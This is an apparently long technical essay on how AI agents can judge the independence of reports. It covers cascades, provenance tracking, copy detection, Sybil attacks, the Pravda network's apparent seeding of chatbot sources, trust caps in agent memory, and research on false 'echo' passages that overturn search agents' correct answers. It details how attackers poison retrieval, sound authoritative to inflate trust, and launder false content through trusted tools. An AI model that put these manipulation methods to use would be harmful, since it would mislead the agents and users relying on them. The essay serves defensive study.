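If support is gone, the chance that Ann and Bob both say so is 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3/2), or 0.595. If it is not, the chance that they both say it is gone is 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7/2), or 0.195. The likelihood ratio is about 3.05, which raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.75. If Carol's test disagrees, her probability falls to 0.57, so the majority verdict is still more likely. An agent that reads a hundred such posts should also stop at 0.75, which is less than the 0.845 it would get from two independent reports.

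The chance that a cascade settles on the wrong answer is

(1 − *p*)(2 − *p*) ÷ 2(1 − *p* + *p*²)

where *p* is the reliability of each person's evidence. At 70% reliability, about a quarter of cascades are wrong. They also start early. There is a 79% chance that the third person is already in one, and after ten people the chance is over 99.9%.

If the developers had posted their test results as well as their verdicts, the evidence would have kept accumulating, and a long enough run of contrary results would have changed their minds. An agent therefore learns more from a post that gives the version the author installed and the error they got than from one that only warns people not to upgrade.

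A cascade is also easy to overturn because it rests on the evidence of a few early people. Suppose the agent runs its own test, which is right 95% of the time, and connects to the database successfully. This result lowers the odds from 3.05 to 0.16, which is a probability of about 0.14, no matter how many developers have posted the opposite.

Greenberg suggested that the beta amyloid claim might be an information cascade, but noted that biomedical claims can persist after other researchers contradict them. The model fits that case only in part, because Carol's contrary evidence stays private, whereas the evidence against the beta amyloid claim appeared in six published papers. Greenberg thought that many later authors may not have known about those papers, because no review mentioned them.

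### What an agent should record

An agent can avoid much of this tracing by recording where a report came from when it first reads it. The table lists five especially useful pieces of information, with what the agent might record for one of the blog posts about the database.

| Field | Entry for a blog post | How the agent can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A forum user's failed connection after upgrading | To group reports that come from the same observation |
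| Parent record | The forum post, which the blogger links to | To go back one step and compare the two versions |
| Channel | A web search for "dropped support" and the database's name | To notice that the search was likely to find only one side |
| Time | Posted on 4 March, read on 9 March | To rule out copying in the wrong direction and to spot outdated reports |
| Steps | The blogger turned a connection error into "dropped support"; the agent summarised the post | To find where the claim changed |

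The agent should record the page it read as the parent, even if that page cites something more authoritative. It should also note whether it has opened the origin or only read about it. Otherwise, its notes will contain misleading citations like those from authors who cited the Porter and Jick letter without reading it.

The record of steps should include the original wording. "I get a connection error after upgrading" is an observation, while "the library has dropped support" is one explanation of it. *Micropublications*, a 2014 proposal for describing scientific claims in machine-readable form, lets an author cite a particular claim and link it to the data and methods behind it. When a citation points to a whole document, readers have to work out which sentence, if any, supports the claim.

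Bara represents provenance as a graph, with an arrow from one item to another whenever information from the first was available in producing the second. This test is broader than citation, since a blog post would count as a descendant of the forum post if the blogger had read it, even without linking to it. If the graph shows that a new report came entirely from reports the agent already has, the agent can ignore it. The agent can also give all records from one origin a shared label, called a family identifier, so that a later session can group them without tracing them again.

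### Inferring copying from shared mistakes

Many web pages don't link to their sources, and older notes in an agent's memory may have no record of where they came from. The agent can still look for signs of copying in the reports themselves. If two students give the same right answer in an exam, a teacher has little reason to suspect copying, but the same unusual wrong answer suggests that one copied the other.

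In 2009 Xin Luna Dong, Laure Berti-Equille and Divesh Srivastava used this idea to detect copying between data sources. Their method belongs to data fusion, which Joglekar, Rekatsinas and colleagues (*SLiMFast*, 2015) describe as resolving conflicts between sources that provide information about the same things. In the usual set-up, each item has one true value, and each source has an accuracy, the probability that a value it provides is correct.

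Suppose two websites list technical details of many software libraries, such as the version that removed each feature. Each site is right 80% of the time, and each detail has ten possible false values, all equally likely. If one site copies from the other, it copies 80% of its entries and researches the rest independently.

| What the two sites list | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies | Ratio in favour of copying |
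|---|---|---|---|
| The same true value | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.768 | 1.2 |
| The same false value | 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 10 = 0.004 | 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.004 = 0.161 | 40 |
| Different values | 1 − 0.64 − 0.004 = 0.356 | 0.2 × 0.356 = 0.071 | 0.2 |

A shared true value is weak evidence of copying, because two accurate sites would usually agree anyway. A shared false value is strong evidence, because two independent sites would rarely make the same mistake. The agent can give each entry a likelihood ratio for copying and multiply the ratios. Suppose two sites share ten true values and two false ones and differ on three. With ratios of 1.2 for each shared true value, 40 for each shared false value and 0.2 for each difference, the combined ratio is 1.2¹⁰ × 40² × 0.2³, or about 80 to 1 in favour of copying. If the two shared false values had been true, the ratio would have been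 about 14 to 1 against copying, although the sites would have agreed just as often.

The agent should therefore compare details that authors can get wrong in many ways. Whether a library has dropped support is a yes-or-no question, so two independent sources that are both wrong must agree. With one possible false value instead of ten, a shared mistake favours copying over independent error by only 4.2 to 1. A version number can be wrong in many ways, so if the forum poster gave the wrong one and all three blog posts give the same number, the bloggers probably copied it.

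A shared mistake is weaker evidence of copying when the mistake is common. If half of all errors about a detail take the same form, sharing that error favours copying by about 8 to 1 instead of 40 to 1. Two developers with the same outdated driver might also report an identical false error without either copying the other. It would then be wrong to infer copying, but the reports would still not be independent.

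The agent also has to know which values are false. Joglekar and colleagues note that most data-fusion methods start without verified answers. These methods commonly estimate the true values and the sources' accuracies together in repeated rounds, with few guarantees that the result will be right. In some of their tests, ten verified answers were enough for *SLiMFast* to identify more than 90% of the true values. A coding agent could verify a few details against the library's official documentation and then check which websites got them wrong.

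If a copied page contains no mistakes, this method will give little evidence of copying. It also doesn't establish who copied whom, since the ratios above are the same in either direction, though publication dates may help.

### Why the text alone cannot settle the question

Bara proved that no rule lets an agent reliably recognise copied reports in every case just by reading them, even if the agent knows exactly how accurate the sources are.

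If an agent starts from even odds and its sources are right 70% of the time, a report and its exact copy justify a probability of 0.70, while two independent reports justify 0.845. The agent sees the same text in both cases, so a rule that uses only the text and the sources' reliability must give the same answer in both.

Whatever answer the rule gives, it will be wrong in at least one of the situations by at least half the distance between 0.70 and 0.845, which is 0.072. For two reports with reliability *p*, the unavoidable error is

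*p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1) ÷ 2[*p*² + (1 − *p*)²]

Choosing an answer at random does not reduce the expected error below this limit. The unavoidable error also grows with the number of reports. Five identical reports justify a probability of 0.70 if four are copies and 0.986 if all are independent, so the unavoidable error is half the difference, or 0.143.

The theorem still allows an agent to make a sensible estimate. If the agent thinks before reading two reports that copying is as likely as not, the correct probability that their claim is true is about 0.75 after reading them. This estimate is right on average, although it is too high when the second report is a copy and too low when it is independent. The theorem also allows for detecting copies from shared mistakes, because that method uses extra information, including the sources' answers to other questions and some knowledge of which answers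 are false.

The same problem affected the filter that Bara tested, which groups similar reports and counts each group once. The experiment used fictional companies so that the language model could not know the answers from training. For each company, the model read memos about quarterly revenue and estimated the total. Bara then varied two things separately, creating four combinations:

- **Ancestry:** the four reports came either from one memo or from four independent memos.
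- **Wording:** a program replaced the explanations in the four reports with text from templates, so that they were worded either alike or differently. The revenue estimates did not change.

The filter converted each explanation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and grouped explanations with similar embeddings. Ideally, it would have found one group when the reports came from one memo and four when they came from four. Instead, across 200 fictional companies, the number of groups changed by an average of 1.425 when the wording changed and by only 0.040 when the number of memos changed.

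Adjusting the filter did not solve the problem. At a threshold that Bara chose to balance performance across the four combinations, the filter merged 62% of pairs from different memos with similar wording and separated 85% of pairs from the same memo with different wording. At every threshold, at least one of these error rates was 84.6% or higher. The errors also affected the final estimates. When reports from one memo had different wording, the filter's range of estimates contained the true revenue 12.5 percentage points less often than when their wording was similar.

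This was a deliberately difficult test of one type of filter, using one small model. The templates also removed any clues in the original explanations, whereas a blogger's paraphrase might keep an unusual phrase or a mistaken version number. Similar wording can therefore be a good reason to check whether two reports share an origin, but the agent shouldn't merge them on that basis alone.

### What complete provenance still misses

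Two reports can share a cause that doesn't appear even in a full record of every link, date and edit behind them. In Bara's examples, two developers use the same outdated driver, and two datasets sample the same population. The agent can look for such causes by asking which tools, data and assumptions each observer used.

Answers from language models can share an origin in training data. Suppose an agent asks two copies of a model whether the library still supports the database, without giving them any documents. Both may answer from the same forum post, seen during training, but the provenance record would show two answers with no parent. Bara therefore argues that provenance should cover all the information a model had access to, including what it learned in training, and not only the documents it retrieved. Few agents could produce such a record, so an answer a model gives from memory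 should count as a report of unknown origin.

Tracing citations backwards also finds only the papers that authors chose to cite. Someone who followed the references back from a typical paper on beta amyloid would probably have missed the six critical papers, which Greenberg found by searching the whole literature on the subject. Similarly, an agent that has traced all five reports about the database should also search for developers who upgraded and still connected successfully.

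A complete provenance record can still lead back to a mistaken observation. The forum user may have seen the connection error that every blog post describes but misunderstood its cause. The agent can use the record to find the observation it needs to check, but it then has to check it by some other means, such as running its own test.

Finally, people may lie about where their reports came from. If an agent gives more weight to independent reports, anyone who wants to influence it has a reason to hide a shared origin. Bara suggests that cryptography might one day allow sources to prove that their reports have different recorded origins without revealing what those origins are. For instance, a journalist could show that two accounts came from different people without naming either. But such a proof would be of little use if one person had invented both accounts.

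## Stopping one party from posing as many sources

Someone who wanted a coding agent to believe that a library had dropped support for a database could open a hundred accounts and post the claim from each, which is called a Sybil attack. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur of Microsoft Research asked whether a computer can determine from messages alone how many separate parties it is dealing with.

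Douceur was writing about peer-to-peer systems, in which users' computers store files and do work for one another without a central server. Such a system might keep a file on five remote computers so that the file survives if one of them is hostile. This protection fails if the five are one computer using five names.

### Why strangers are hard to count

A computer has three ways to learn that two identities belong to different parties. A trusted agency can vouch for them, identities the computer has already accepted can vouch for them, or the computer can test them itself. The only direct test is a task that two parties could do but one could not, such as solving a different mathematical puzzle for each identity within a time limit, or storing a large amount of data for each.

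Douceur proved that testing and vouching both have severe limits:

- An attacker with 50 times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as at least 50 participants.
- If the tests happen at different times, one attacker can pass any number of them by using the same hardware again for each.
- If a newcomer needs *q* existing identities to vouch for it, *q* attackers working together can bring in an unlimited number of fake identities.
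- If honest participants do not coordinate when they run their tests, even the weakest attacker can present one identity for every *q* of them. With 1,000 honest participants and ten vouchers per newcomer, that makes 100 identities.

A system without an authority can rule out Sybil attacks only if all participants have nearly equal resources, everyone tests all identities at the same time, and the number of identities required to vouch for a new one is greater than the number of attackers. Douceur argued that no large system could realistically meet these conditions. An agent reading the web is even worse off, because it cannot set puzzles for the people who wrote the posts.

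### Authorities, costs and trust networks

The simplest defence is an authority that gives each person one identity. It may be a company that issues certificates, but many systems rely on an authority implicitly. One storage system that Douceur describes identified computers partly by their internet addresses, so it depended on the organisation that allocates those addresses. A proposed privacy feature for internet addresses, unrelated to storage, would have undermined this defence. A software registry that lets only a library's maintainers publish new versions is also an authority, so the agent has good reason to believe that a release note there came from them.

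*SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2008) lists drawbacks of a central authority. It may be hard to find one that users everywhere will trust, its failure would affect the whole system, and people may stay away if they have to pay or give sensitive information.

Another defence is to make each identity expensive. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, analysed this for markets that pay people for data used to train AI models. Suppose two providers own data that is worth $100 together and nothing separately. The Shapley value, a common method of dividing the money, gives each provider $50. But if one provider splits their data between two accounts, and all three parts are needed for the data to be worth anything, each account gets $33.33 and the provider who cheated gets $66.67 in total.

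With *k* accounts, the provider gets *k*/(*k* + 1) of the money, so each new account adds less than the one before. The second adds $16.67, the third $8.33 and the fourth $5. If an account costs $6, the provider will stop at three. A fee limits the attack but does not prevent it, and someone who wants to influence an agent may be willing to pay far more than the fee. Attackers can also avoid some of the expense or work of creating accounts. Yu and colleagues note that they can acquire internet addresses in bulk and get other people to solve puzzles meant to keep out machines.

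SybilGuard instead uses a network of people who trust one another, such as colleagues and relatives. An attacker can create any number of fake identities and link them to each other, but linking them to honest people requires winning those people's trust. These links to honest people are called attack edges, and a large group of fake identities may have only a few of them.

SybilGuard detects this without anyone needing a map of the whole network:

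1. Each participant randomly pairs incoming links with outgoing links and keeps the pairing fixed. A message that arrives by a particular link always leaves by the same one.
2. Each participant sends out routes of a fixed length that follow these pairings. If two routes cross the same link in the same direction, they stay together from then on.
3. A participant accepts a newcomer if enough of their routes cross. Long routes between honest people usually do.
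4. A fake identity's route can reach the honest part of the network only over an attack edge. Routes that cross the same attack edge merge and differ only in how many steps they have left, so the number of fake identities that can get in over each edge is at most the length of a route.

The routes have to be long, about 2,000 steps in a simulated network of a million people. *SybilLimit*, also published in 2008 by Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, greatly reduced the number of fake identities that get in. In the table, *n* is the number of honest people, and O(log *n*) means the number grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of *n*.

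| | SybilGuard | SybilLimit |
|---|---|---|
| Fake identities accepted per attack edge, in general | O(√*n* log *n*) | O(log *n*) |
| The same, with a million honest people | about 2,000 | about 10 |
| Attack edges beyond which the guarantee fails | about 15,000 | about 100,000 |
| Attack edges needed for fake identities to outnumber honest people | about 500 | nearly 100,000 |

Both systems assume that the network is fast mixing, which means that a walk that follows links at random soon reaches a place that hardly depends on where it started. Yu and colleagues tested SybilLimit on data from three real networks and concluded that walks of 10 to 20 steps were long enough.

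Mohaisen, Yun and Kim measured this directly in *Measuring the Mixing Time of Social Graphs* (2010) and found much slower mixing. A random walk needed 100 to 400 steps before its position was roughly independent of its starting point on Facebook, YouTube and a network of computer science co-authors, and 1,500 to 2,500 steps on the blogging site LiveJournal. They also point out that the SybilLimit tests removed people with few links, which speeds up mixing, and did not measure how many honest people the system rejected. Networks based on real acquaintance, where a link is the best evidence of trust, tended to mix especially slowly.

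Longer routes would help honest people find each other but are also more likely to stray into the fake part of the network. The chance of straying is at most the number of attack edges times the length of the route, divided by the number of honest people. With 1,000 attack edges and a million honest people, the chance is at most 1% for a route of 10 steps and 40% for a route of 400.

### Why counting people is not counting evidence

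Even a perfect identity check would show only how many people are speaking. That is enough for an election, where each person should have one vote whatever their reasons. But if a hundred real developers repost one article about the database, the agent has only one piece of evidence, even though they all pass the check.

Counting people can also make the agent miss evidence. Bara notes that one agent can have several independent observations, just as many agents can share one evidence root. For example, a developer might fail to connect to the database with the new version, then find in the library's code that the maintainers have deleted the database driver. These two observations could be wrong for different reasons, but a rule that gives each person one vote would count them as one.

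Identity still matters if a source might be lying. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the developer is dishonest and would report both observations whatever the truth. If the developer is honest, each observation is right 70% of the time, with separate errors. Starting from even odds, one report raises the probability that support is gone to 0.66, and both raise it to 0.75. If the two reports came from different people, each with a separate 10% chance of being dishonest, the probability would be 0.80. A second observation from the same person is therefore useful, but less useful than one from someone else.

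### Weighting similar reports and grouping by evidence

Two methods from 2026 try to limit the influence of repeated material without checking who posted it. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer, 2026) describes one for news feeds. It gives each post a weight, the probability that the feed will show it, and makes similar posts share their weight. Adding near-copies of a post should hardly affect the weight of unrelated posts. No post's weight should fall to zero, because an attacker could then silence someone by copying their posts.

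The method needs a measure of the distance between posts. It links every pair of posts closer than some threshold, treats posts with exactly the same links as one group, and divides the weight equally among the groups. It then repeats this for every threshold up to a chosen maximum and averages the results, so that what counts as a copy doesn't depend on a single threshold.

Suppose the maximum threshold is 1, the forum post and its three copies are all 0.1 apart, and the release note is more than 1 away from them. At thresholds below 0.1, the method counts five separate reports, so the forum post and its copies get 80% of the weight. At higher thresholds, it counts the forum post and its copies as one group and the release note as another, so each group gets 50%. The average share for the forum post and its copies is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 50%, or 53%. With a hundred near-identical reports instead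 of four, their share would still be under 55%, whereas equal weighting would give them 99%.

Berriaud and colleagues proved that such a limit holds for any number of near-copies. They also simulated an attacker who added 20 variants of one post to a feed of 26 posts. When all posts had equal weight, the campaign took up nearly half of the feed. Their method cut its share to about that of a few independent posts, but it also cut the share of six similar posts by independent users. If the distance measure cannot distinguish a campaign from real agreement, the method discounts both.

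An attacker can get more weight by making the messages less alike, and the method cannot detect that they share an origin. The method also produces shares of attention, which are not probabilities, so a 47% share for the release note does not mean the claim has a 47% chance of being true.

Burnat and Davidson group data that appears to be the same material, based on evidence such as a shared source label or very similar content. They then calculate payments for each group instead of each account. They tested this in a simulated market with eight providers, measuring how much an attack changed the attacker's total payment. A value of 1 means the attacker gained nothing.

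| Attack using several accounts | Paying each account | Grouping by source label | Grouping by true owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitting duplicates | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Splitting data with no overlap | 1.60 | 1.61 | 1.00 |

Grouping by source label stopped attackers from profiting from duplicates, but not from splitting a contribution across accounts, because the parts have nothing in common. Only knowing who owned each account stopped that. Splitting is a serious problem for a payment system, but it matters less to an agent deciding what to believe. If one person posts two real and different observations from two accounts, the agent does have two observations, and its only mistake is to treat the two accounts' honesty as independent.

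Merging sources too readily can be worse than doing nothing. When Burnat and Davidson set a loose similarity threshold, the method merged data from unrelated providers, and the gain from splitting rose to 1.84. The right threshold also depended on the material, so an agent cannot safely reuse one that worked on another kind of data. For images, a threshold of 0.90 or higher stopped the near-duplicate attack, while for news articles it had to be 0.90 or lower.

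The table shows how many sources each approach would count in five situations. The last column assumes the agent has accurate records of where the reports came from. If the agent groups reports only by similarity, it will make the same mistakes as clone-robust weighting.

| Situation | Identity check | Clone-robust weighting | Grouping by evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person posts the same claim from 100 accounts | 1 | About 1 | 1 |
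| 100 people repeat one article in similar words | 100 | About 1 | 1 |
| 100 people repeat one article in very different words | 100 | Up to 100 | 1 |
| Two people describe separate observations in the same words | 2 | About 1 | 2 |
| One person describes two observations in different words | 1 | 2 | 2 |

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is an example of one party appearing as many sources. It has roughly 150 websites in dozens of languages, which mostly republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin accounts. The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, estimated that the network publishes at least 3.6 million articles a year. The sites have few human readers, and the group suggested that their purpose might be to get material into the data that language models learn from or search.

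In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published an audit that asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about 33% of 450 responses, and 56 responses linked to the network's articles. Some questions were neutral, but others assumed the claim was true or came from a user who wanted help spreading it. The audit therefore shows that chatbots can repeat the network's claims, but not how often they do so in ordinary use.

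Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*, tested four chatbots and found much lower rates. About 5% of responses repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites, often with a warning that the claims were disputed. The references appeared mostly in answers to questions that reliable outlets had hardly covered. The researchers concluded that a lack of other sources explained these answers better than successful manipulation of the models did.

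Later in 2025 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, asked four chatbots 300 questions about the war in Ukraine in five languages. About 18% of responses cited sources linked to the Russian state, a broader category than the Pravda network. The share was lowest for neutral questions and highest for questions that asked for material to support a pro-Russian view. Question wording may therefore explain part of the difference between the other two studies.

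Discounting copies will not make up for a lack of other sources. If an agent finds only 40 pages from the network, it can correctly count them as one source and still have only a false report to go on. Clone-robust weighting would give those pages all of the weight, because the weights always add up to 100%. The agent also needs to judge whether that one source deserves any trust, and to leave the question open if the source does not.

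### Capping trust by channel

*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) tested a way to stop one party from posing as many sources in an agent's memory. The memory, Nous, stores a probability for each possible value of a fact, such as which database a project uses. Each new report has a reliability *r* between 0 and 1. If there are only two possible values, Nous multiplies the odds of the value the report supports by *r*/(1 − *r*).

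At first, this calculation did not improve the results. Singh tested the memory on 385 questions about long conversations, then replaced the Bayesian update with a rule that kept the latest value. The simple rule did slightly better according to a language-model judge (72.5 against 69.6) and about as well on word overlap with the correct answers (36.3 against 36.8). The conversations rarely contained conflicting claims of different quality. The memory also gave every report the same reliability, so it mostly followed whichever value was recent or often repeated.

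Singh confirmed this with simulated sequences of conflicting reports. With a fixed reliability, Bayesian updating found the current value 67% of the time, compared with 74% for keeping the latest value. When each report's reliability instead reflected how trustworthy its source actually was, Bayesian updating was right every time.

Real reports do not come with such a figure, so Singh had a language model estimate it from the wording. Phrases like "I think" lowered the estimate, and words like "confirmed" raised it. In tests where confident speakers were usually right, the memory was correct 100% of the time, compared with 67% for keeping the latest value and 90% for a language model that read all the statements. In tests where the false statements were the confident ones, the memory was never correct. An attacker can exploit this by sounding sure. When Singh wrote false claims in an authoritative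 style, the model gave them an average reliability of 0.96.

Singh's solution is to cap the trust that wording can earn:

*r* = min(trust in the channel, trust in the wording)

A channel is the way a report reaches the agent, such as a web search or a message from the user. If the agent gives web pages a trust of 0.2, a claim marked "confirmed" on a web page still gets 0.2. If it trusts the user at 0.9 but the user says "I might be wrong", the user's report may get only 0.3.

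Singh then simulated an attack on a belief that rested on four trusted reports. The false reports came through a channel with a trust of 0.2. The table shows how often they changed the belief, with 400 trials per entry.

| How the memory decides | 1 false report | 3 false reports | 10 false reports | 50 false reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the latest value | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Follows the majority | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
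| Trusts the wording | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Caps trust by channel | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When Singh gave the false reports the same trust as the true ones, the attack again succeeded every time, so the protection came from the trust levels rather than from Bayesian updating itself.

The cap worked at any volume if the channel's trust was 0.5 or lower, and it failed above about 0.55. Each report multiplies the odds by 1 at a trust of 0.5, which changes nothing, and by 1.22 at 0.55. If the four true reports each have a trust of 0.9, they set the odds at 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1. Overturning those odds takes 44 false reports at a trust of 0.55, but only 22 at 0.6. Because the memory treats every report as independent, enough copies can overturn the true reports at any trust above 0.5. The neutral level, at which a report doesn't change the odds, depends on how many values are possible. With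 ten possible values, Singh's general formula puts it at 0.1, so a channel with a trust of 0.2 would no longer be safe.

The cap also fails if false content passes through a tool that the agent trusts. Suppose a summarising tool with a trust of 0.9 summarises a false web page. If the summary inherits the tool's trust, the attack succeeds 100% of the time. If the summary keeps the web page's trust, the success rate returns to 0%. The agent would need to track the origin of content through every tool it uses. Singh describes this requirement but did not build a system that meets it.

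The cap also blocks true corrections that come through weak channels. When Singh sent these through a channel with a trust of 0.3, average accuracy fell from 100% to 54%. Accuracy was 88% in tests with few conflicting reports and 21% in tests with many. This may be partly because a report with trust below the neutral level counts against the claim it supports. With two possible values, a report at 0.3 multiplies the claim's odds by 0.43, as if its source were usually wrong. That makes sense for a known liar but not for a stranger on a forum, whose report should at worst leave the odds unchanged. Raising the trust of such reports to the neutral level would stop them from counting against the claim, and any number of false reports would still have no effect, but the agent would still ignore the true corrections.

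All of these tests used synthetic data, and Singh assigned the trust levels by hand. Singh also tried the memory in a simple coding assistant working on one project. An ordinary memory accepted a false web report that the project had moved to a different database, while the capped memory did not. But the capped memory gave the wrong answer when a true correction came through a weak channel, a case the ordinary memory got right. A real agent would also have to decide how much to trust each channel. If it gave the whole web a single trust level, it would trust the library's official documentation only as much as a site in the Pravda network.

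An agent can partly avoid this drawback by treating a report from a weak channel as a reason to investigate. If the forum poster is the first to notice that the library has dropped support, the cap will keep the post from changing the agent's belief. But the agent can still run its own test, and the result will reach it through a channel the poster does not control.

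## Searching past copies for independent evidence

A report from a weak channel can give an agent a reason to investigate, but an ordinary search may find only more copies of the report. Many agents search by retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program called a retriever finds the few passages in a collection that are most similar to the agent's query, and a language model answers from them. Retrievers typically score each document on its own, as *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (Ross, van der Vegt, Koopman and colleagues, 2026) explains. A passage therefore loses no points for repeating what a higher-ranked passage already contains.

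Suppose the coding agent has read the forum post but hasn't found the release note, and searches for "library dropped support for database". The three blog posts contain almost exactly those words. If the retriever returns three passages, all three can come from the blog posts. The release note may mention the change in one line of a long list, so it ranks lower and the agent never sees it.

### How echoes hide the primary source

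*EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) measured this effect on 1,114 questions and a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages. Each search returned three passages, and an agent could search up to four times. Each question required facts from more than one article. For example, one question asks when the person who had William Flannery as an architect entered the publishing business. Flannery's article identifies that person as William Randolph Hearst, and Hearst's article gives the year, 1887. Yang and colleagues call the passage that contains the answer the primary evidence.

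They then added up to eight echoes to the collection. These were short passages, written by a language model, that gave the year as 1890 without any support. For comparison, they made true echoes by changing only the answer in the same passages, so an agent could not use style, length or number of copies to tell true from false. The primary passage stayed in the collection throughout.

Their main measure is deference, the share of an agent's correct answers that changed to the false claim after the researchers added echoes. In the four agents they examined most closely, a single false echo overturned 29–48% of correct answers. Eight echoes overturned 58–73% across five general-purpose models and seven search agents trained by reinforcement learning. A model with 32 billion parameters did no better than one with 7 billion.

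Eight true echoes raised the four agents' accuracy from 17–26% to 48–57%, and eight false ones lowered it to 5–9%. Because the starting accuracy was low, the deference figures describe only the minority of questions these agents could already answer.

Yang and colleagues also separated the attempts in which three of their agents retrieved the primary passage from those in which they missed it:

| Agent (7 billion parameters) | Echoes | Retrieved the primary passage | Deference after retrieving it | Deference after missing it |
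|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search training | 1 | 53% | 39% | 52% |
| No search training | 8 | 20% | 31% | 70% |
| Rewarded for correct answers | 1 | 72% | 27% | 57% |
| Rewarded for correct answers | 8 | 31% | 34% | 82% |
| Also penalised for wrong answers | 1 | 65% | 31% | 66% |
| Also penalised for wrong answers | 8 | 22% | 25% | 85% |

With more echoes, the agents found the primary passage much less often. When they did find it, they deferred to eight echoes about as often as to one, although the agent rewarded only for correct answers deferred somewhat more. Yang and colleagues concluded that the agents fail at finding evidence rather than at weighing it. Echoes fill the top results and also cause agents to stop searching early. Search-R1, one of the trained agents, made about 2.5 searches per question on the original collection and 1.9 with eight echoes, whether the echoes were true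 or false.

Other results in the same paper complicate this conclusion. The attempts that got past eight echoes may have involved easier questions, so they are not directly comparable to the attempts with one echo. When forced to search at least three times, Search-R1 retrieved the primary passage for 30% of all questions, up from 13%, but still deferred 56% of the time.

Extra searches help little if the agent uses them to look for the answer it already has. In one example, the question was who wrote "The Story", a song Brandi Carlile performs. Tim Hanseroth's name appeared in the echoes, so Search-R1 searched for it, found that he writes songs with Carlile, and gave him as the answer. The correct answer was Phil Hanseroth, which the agent could have found in the article about the song.

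### Training an agent to keep searching

Yang and colleagues blame the usual training reward, which gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A wrong guess scores the same as admitting ignorance, and stopping at the first plausible answer is usually rewarded when the collection contains no false echoes. They trained a model this way and tested it on questions whose evidence they had deleted. The share it declined to answer fell from 47% to 3–14% within 100 training steps.

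Their alternative, EchoSpec, trains agents on altered collections as well as the original one:

| Change to the collection | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Add paraphrases of the primary passage | The original answer |
| Add false echoes | The original answer |
| Add true echoes | The original answer |
| Edit the primary passage to give a different answer | The new answer |
| Remove the passages that contain the answer | Abstain |

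No simple rule works for all five cases. An agent that follows the majority fails on false echoes, one that relies on what it learned in training fails on the edited passage, and one that always abstains fails on every case except the last.

In the first of two training stages, a larger model receives a hint naming the articles that lead to the answer, and it demonstrates how to search for them. The researchers keep a demonstration only if it ends correctly, reaches each article through something the model had already read, and never mentions the hint. They then remove the hint and train the smaller model on about 3,600 of these demonstrations.

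The second stage is reinforcement learning with this reward:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct answer, with the primary passage retrieved | 1 |
| Correct answer, without the primary passage | 0.25 |
| Abstaining when the evidence is missing | 1 |
| Abstaining when the evidence is available | 0 |
| Wrong answer | −*λ* |

The agent also earns a bonus for retrieving the primary passage and the articles that lead to it, whether or not it then answers. This encourages searching without encouraging guesses.

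The penalty *λ* determines how confident the agent should be before it answers. Suppose the agent has retrieved the primary passage and its answer has probability *p* of being correct. Answering earns *p* − *λ*(1 − *p*) on average, and abstaining earns 0, so the agent should answer only if

*p* > *λ*/(1 + *λ*)

Yang and colleagues set *λ* at 0.1, which makes the threshold about 9%. Without the primary passage, a correct answer scores only 0.25, and the threshold rises to 0.1/0.35, or about 29%. Both figures assume the collection contains the answer. An agent that suspects the evidence is missing should be more cautious, because abstaining would then score 1.

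These thresholds suit a quiz in which a wrong answer does little harm. To make an agent wait for 80% confidence even after finding the primary passage, *λ* would have to be 4. An agent deciding whether to store a claim in lasting memory might need a threshold of at least 80%.

A common training method would have made the size of *λ* irrelevant. It scores several attempts at the same question by subtracting their average reward from each reward, then dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose three attempts abstain and earn 0, while three give wrong answers and earn −*λ*. The average is −*λ*/2, and each reward differs from it by *λ*/2, which is also the standard deviation. The scores are therefore +1 and −1 whatever *λ* is. In a trial with *λ* at 0.1, a model trained this way soon abstained on 61–79% of the questions it could have answered from the collection. Yang and colleagues therefore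 subtracted the average but did not divide by the standard deviation.

### The deference that remained

After both stages, deference to eight echoes fell to 29–31% in three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The seven existing search agents deferred 59–73% of the time. In the 7-billion-parameter model, deference was 47% after the first stage alone and 69% after the second stage alone, so the reward worked only after the model had learned how to search.

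For the Flannery question, the trained agent searched for Flannery, then Hearst's biography, then Hearst's entry into publishing, and found 1887 in the last search. Search-R1 stopped after one search and answered 1890. The retriever also helped the trained agent by leaving out passages it had already returned, so each query brought up new ones.

With eight echoes, the trained 7-billion-parameter agent still found the primary passage for only 26% of questions. Search-R1 found it slightly more often when forced to search three times, but the trained agent deferred about half as often. The training must therefore have changed how the agent treated unsupported claims as well as how well it searched.

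Some of this caution may be specific to the training material. The same agent deferred to echoes 19% of the time when they came from the model that wrote the training echoes, and 39% of the time when they came from a different model. Most of the difference came from attempts in which the agent missed the primary passage.

It also remained poor at recognising missing evidence. It abstained on 38% of questions when the researchers had deleted the evidence, compared with 28% when the evidence was available. They did not combine deletion with false echoes, so their results do not show how often it would abstain if it could find only echoes.

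Filtering out echoes helps less without better searching. TrustRAG, a filter that removes clusters of similar passages, reduced the untrained model's deference to eight echoes from 59% to 23%. But the model answered only 9% of all questions correctly, compared with 17% for the trained agent, because removing copies does not add sources the search missed. Combining the filter with the trained agent reduced deference to 13% and raised accuracy to 19%.

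### When repetition does no harm

Ross and colleagues tested repetition without a search. They gave one to five documents about fictional events to four models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, then asked questions the models could not answer from training. Every document supported the correct answer. Depending on the test, the documents were exact copies, paraphrases of one document, or texts from different genres, such as news, blogs and encyclopaedia entries.

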